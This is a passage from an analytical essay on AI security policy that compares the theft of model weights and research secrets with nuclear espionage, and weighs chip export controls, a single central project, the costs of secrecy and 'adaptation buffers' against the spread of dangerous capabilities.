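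A stolen model also goes out of date. Recent estimates mostly put open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones, so anyone can soon download roughly what the thief stole. While that continues, stealing a model saves even a country with no AI industry less than a year. Khan's theft could save Pakistan more time because nobody was about to publish URENCO's designs. But a spy can steal repeatedly, as Fuchs did for about seven years, and an intelligence service that could copy every new model would keep up with its developer.

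Aschenbrenner accepts part of this, writing that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not have helped China much. He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. China could then run many copies to design its next model, so the stolen one would not go out of date in the usual way. The nuclear cases can't test this claim, because a stolen bomb design could not improve itself. China would still need chips to run the automated researchers and test their ideas, but Aschenbrenner responds that it may be able to build data centres faster than the United States.

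He also thinks the theft of ideas is more urgent than the theft of weights. He estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and that American companies' secrets could give a rival the equivalent of 10 to 100 times as much computing. By his figures, that is two to four years of progress. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but in 2024 he predicted they would leak the key ones within 12 to 24 months.

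The measured leads are months, not years. Aschenbrenner could reply that they are short because the secrets leaked, and the measurements cannot rule that out. But OpenAI matched Anthropic on a hacking test within 16 days, almost certainly without stealing anything, and DeepSeek's researchers published methods of their own in *Nature*. Independent work probably explains a good part of the catching up, and better security would not slow that work.

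His main historical example is the graphite measurement that the Germans got wrong. In 1940 Szilard had persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish results that would have corrected it. That secrecy helped, but Ord notes that Soviet scientists openly published work on graphite and heavy water as reactor materials, and that countries which could have used it seem not to have noticed. The Germans' mistake therefore lasted partly because they missed published work, and an AI company cannot count on its competitors to miss what is published.

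### Controlling the chips

Groves was wrong about how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb, but he was right that uranium and factories would hold them up more than physics. Libya had a bomb design but never enriched any uranium. If materials were harder to get than secrets, it makes sense to control the materials of AI, where a chip is like a centrifuge and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. Sastry and colleagues examine how far this comparison holds.

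Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of who has uranium and how far it has been enriched. From these they can estimate a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could make enough material for one bomb. Governments could similarly keep a register of advanced chips and check data centres against it. This would be easier than counting centrifuges in one respect, because a single company performs some of the steps in making advanced chips, whereas each of the nuclear goods that supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips would be harder to detect at the border than uranium, because they are not radioactive, so a radiation detector cannot find them in a container.

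AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no ingredient that governments can deny to others as they can plutonium or enriched uranium, and that compute is only the nearest equivalent. Customers can also use chips without owning them. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but Chinese companies have rented them elsewhere in Asia, which led to the tighter American rules of 2026. Enforcing chip controls now includes checking who logs in to the chips from abroad, a check that had no equivalent in stopping Libya from importing centrifuges.

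Controls also give the countries they exclude a reason to build their own supply. Sastry and colleagues expect American export controls to encourage a chip industry that uses no American parts. URENCO likewise began as a way to escape dependence on American enriched uranium. That effort took more than a decade, so a chip control could still be useful for years before it produced a competitor.

A more serious difficulty is that chip controls mainly restrict training. Once someone publishes a model's weights, others can use it without training it, and Sastry and colleagues can find no nuclear parallel to that. Some specialised models, including ones that could be misused in biology, need little computing power. The cost of training a model of any given ability also falls, perhaps by half every six months.

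Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking in the same way. At first, inspectors could have watched a few mines and plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that a policy has to choose between limiting who builds the most powerful model at any given time and limiting who has a particular ability, such as breaking into a power grid. Export controls can do the first, because building the most powerful model takes an enormous number of chips, but they cannot permanently keep a particular ability away from someone with eight chips in a basement.

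Sastry and colleagues largely agree. They write that chip controls may determine when a capability spreads and who gets it first, more than whether it spreads. The controls are therefore a way to delay the spread, and delay was also the most that American officials hoped for when they tried to block Pakistan's orders.

### One project or several

A central project has fewer people to watch than an industry does. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* people leaks that year is 0.999*ⁿ*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999*ⁿ*. For any yearly probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

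The Manhattan Project suggests a higher rate. If one to two per cent of the few hundred people who knew most spied over about three years, the rate was roughly 0.3 to 0.7 per cent a year. The table's last column uses 0.5 per cent.

| People with access | Chance of a leak each year, at 0.1% per person | At 0.5% per person |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 14% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

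Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 greatly reduces the chance of a leak, and the cut has to last. At the lower leak rate, a project with 100 insiders still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one leak in three years.

People do not leak independently, though. Greenglass became a spy because of his wife and her in-laws, and the British mistake about Fuchs came from a vetting system that covered his whole delegation. If leaks come in clusters, the chance of at least one is lower than the table shows for the same average rate, but a project that has one leak is more likely to have several. The table also counts every leak equally, although Fuchs could tell the Soviets far more than Greenglass could. It leaves out hackers, who may not need an insider.

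Attackers will also respond to what the defenders do. If they concentrate on 100 people and raise each one's chance of leaking to 1 per cent, the yearly risk is back to 63 per cent. A central project would invite exactly that. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen* (2025), rivals would see almost any effort to break into it as justified. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do nearly all human mental work.)

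Merging companies also doesn't reduce the number of insiders by itself. If each insider has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, five companies with 1,000 insiders each have a 99 per cent chance of at least one leak a year among them. A single project that kept all 5,000 would have the same chance. The risk falls when fewer people have access, and a private company can restrict access too. Merging does help if the five companies hold much the same secrets, because a thief could steal them from any of the five, and the project can reduce those five targets to one. If each company holds different secrets, merging puts all of them within reach of a single insider like Fuchs.

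Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company does not require permission to read the full weights of its best model. Only small groups would have to accept the strictest conditions. That seems right for weights, since an employee can use a model without being able to copy it. Access to ideas is harder to limit. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and he points out that some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But Los Alamos could not confine theorists such as Fuchs to one part of the project, and people who combine many breakthroughs into one model may need the same wide access.

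Aschenbrenner's support for a government project relies partly on an unnamed security expert, who thought that China could probably steal the weights even from companies that did everything they could, and that only something like a government project would get the risk below 10%. The government has powers that companies lack, such as intensive vetting and the threat of prison, but the Manhattan Project had those powers too. The FBI had agreed not to investigate project staff unless the Army asked, so AI Frontiers cannot be right that everyone who worked on the project went through rigorous FBI checks.

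Anne Neuberger became the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of the agency's secret files in 2013. She told AI Frontiers that the agency then had to accept that trusted insiders could be a threat. It began to watch staff for unusual behaviour and to require two people to approve sensitive actions. Anthropic already has a two-person rule for its model weights, so some of the benefit of such controls does not depend on who runs the project.

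A central project would also have to decide who may use its model. Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. The Manhattan Project had no customers, but a government that kept outsiders from using its best model would lose most of the medical and commercial benefits that justified the cost.

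A rival that cannot steal from an AI project may attack it instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI, by hacking it or bombing its data centres. They think this threat could deter everyone from trying, as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. If they are right about the sabotage, a single site is a liability. Iran guarded its enrichment plants well against spies and inspectors, but this did not protect them from bombing by Israel and the United States.

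### What secrecy costs

Strict security slows research down. Aschenbrenner accepts this and argues that a country is better off working at 90 per cent of its normal speed and keeping its lead than working at full speed while a rival steals everything. Whether he is right depends on how fast the rival would move without stealing. Suppose two countries start level, and one adopts his security measures. If the other works at 50 per cent of the first country's original speed without stealing, the first is nearly ten months ahead after two years. At 80 per cent, the lead is about ten weeks, and at 95 per cent the first country has fallen behind.

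These drawbacks affect mainly the leader. The Soviet programme had less to lose from spies and worked in Moscow. Ord writes that when the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit, a child directed him over the fence to "where they're making the atomic bomb."

Vetting can also drive away the people who do the work. By one measure AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and a government might fail to clear many of them in time, or at all. Others could refuse to take part. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, said that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up. The scientists at Los Alamos, by contrast, had a war to win and few other places to do such work. The United States' treatment of Qian Xuesen showed that driving out a scientist on suspicion can help a rival more than espionage would.

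Wellerstein warns in *Restricted Data* that secrecy tends to outlast its reasons: "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". He would consider secrecy only for information that others are unlikely to discover, that can do much more harm than good, and that someone can control. Most AI research fails the first test, since several companies keep finding similar things within months. These conditions make a better case for guarding model weights than for classifying research. Another company may train an equally good model, but it will not arrive at the same weights by accident, and weights are easier to lock up than ideas because they are stored in a file.

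Secrecy can hide dangers as well. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were misusing its restricted model. To check whether an AI system has goals its makers did not intend, researchers need to examine how it works, and a secret project would let in few of them. During the early Cold War, the United States built a huge arsenal of hydrogen bombs with little serious study of what using them would do, perhaps partly because of secrecy. A project can reduce this problem by letting in cleared outside testers, though its managers usually choose them.

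Aschenbrenner replies that good security makes AI safer because it protects the leader's lead. He thinks the United States could take an extra six months to make sure a dangerous model was under control if it had a lead of one to two years, but not if its lead were only one to two months.

A mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman partly supports him. Two teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of care from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). That care slows the team down by an amount equal to the level chosen. "Enmity", also from 0 to 1, measures how bad it is for a team if the other one wins safely, with 1 being as bad as a disaster.

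When both teams can see who is ahead, the leader can be only so careful before its rival is tempted to overtake it by taking more risks. That limit equals the lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's care level can be at most 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If a theft halves the lead, the chance rises to 75 per cent. If the leader also discovers the theft and enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster becomes 80 per cent.

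Spying probably makes rivals more hostile, at least when they find an unexpected spy in a sensitive place. News of Alan Nunn May's spying broke in early 1946, while governments were discussing international control of atomic energy, and it may have made agreement less likely. But the United States and the Soviet Union had many other reasons to distrust each other. A later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe also finds that a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one, because a team that is far behind may take risks with safety as its only chance of winning. Neither result is a good guide to what governments would do, since a real government can also sabotage its rival, negotiate or go to war.

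The history of the bomb gives a more practical reason not to rely on a lead. Ord estimates that even with security as good as Los Alamos had, the key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A developer that plans to build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards might therefore have almost no time for the safety work. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside the rest of the work.

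### Using the delay

If containment will end anyway, people can use the time before it does to prepare. Toner calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During it, people know what criminals will soon be able to do. For hacking, preparing might mean helping power companies and hospitals secure their systems with the best models before attackers have equally good ones. For biology, it might mean checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner.

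She accepts some secrecy. Companies could lengthen the buffer by waiting a year or two before publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do would also lengthen it. But she rejects a plan to keep dangerous abilities away from everyone indefinitely, which she thinks would require more and more surveillance and still fail.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly propose that governments also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. They observe that controlling who has a technology gets harder as more developers can build it, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones.

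The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), making resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, their main answer to catastrophic risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also published by the institute, they criticise central control for relying on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the whole defence fails at once, and a country that relied on it has no other defence ready.

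Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software. For years, anyone has been able to download free tools that search programs for flaws far faster than a person can. Attackers use them, but so do the people who maintain the programs, who can see more of their own code and fix the flaws they find. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers once knocked major websites offline. They also admit that the American government has done little so far to build resilience, which is a real weakness in their case. A buffer of a few months is useful only if hospitals and power companies can do in that time what many of them have put off for years.

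The buffer might also disappear suddenly. Toner points out that someone could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and nobody can recall those models. Some attacks may have no quick defence even with warning. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, a record, and most estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models are shorter.

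Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of those steps. For biological attacks, an AI model is more like a stolen blueprint than a finished weapon. Terrorists with a model's advice would still have to learn the laboratory work, as Iran's engineers had to learn to assemble centrifuges. But unlike Khan's drawings, a model that can talk a beginner through each mistake might shorten that learning a good deal. Hacking doesn't require the attacker to learn these practical skills, because a model can carry out the attack itself.

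People who favour tighter control can also point out that, after more than eighty years, nine countries have the bomb and no terrorist has ever used one. Sastry and colleagues think the controls probably deserve some of the credit. Toner answers that a bomb still takes as much uranium as it used to, whereas a given AI ability keeps getting cheaper to achieve. That contrast holds for the amount of uranium but less for the work of enriching it, which centrifuges made far easier. The bomb still spread slowly, largely because most governments that could build one did not want to.

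That restraint is harder to reproduce with AI. Governments gave up the bomb in exchange for alliances, trade and a treaty, and other governments could threaten those that refused. These incentives are weaker for a criminal gang with an open-weight model, which has no alliance to lose. The nuclear record therefore gives more hope of limiting how many countries build the most powerful models than of keeping a hacking tool from everyone who would misuse it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* hopes that China and the United States will agree to be the only two countries that develop dangerous AI, but thinks this is unlikely for now.

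Preparing for misuse also does little if the danger comes from the AI system itself. Toner leaves that case out of her argument because people have long dealt with criminals who get better tools, but have never dealt with machines more capable than humans. Someone who mainly fears losing control of such a machine has a stronger reason to want few developers and tight security, even if the secrets could be kept for only a year or two.
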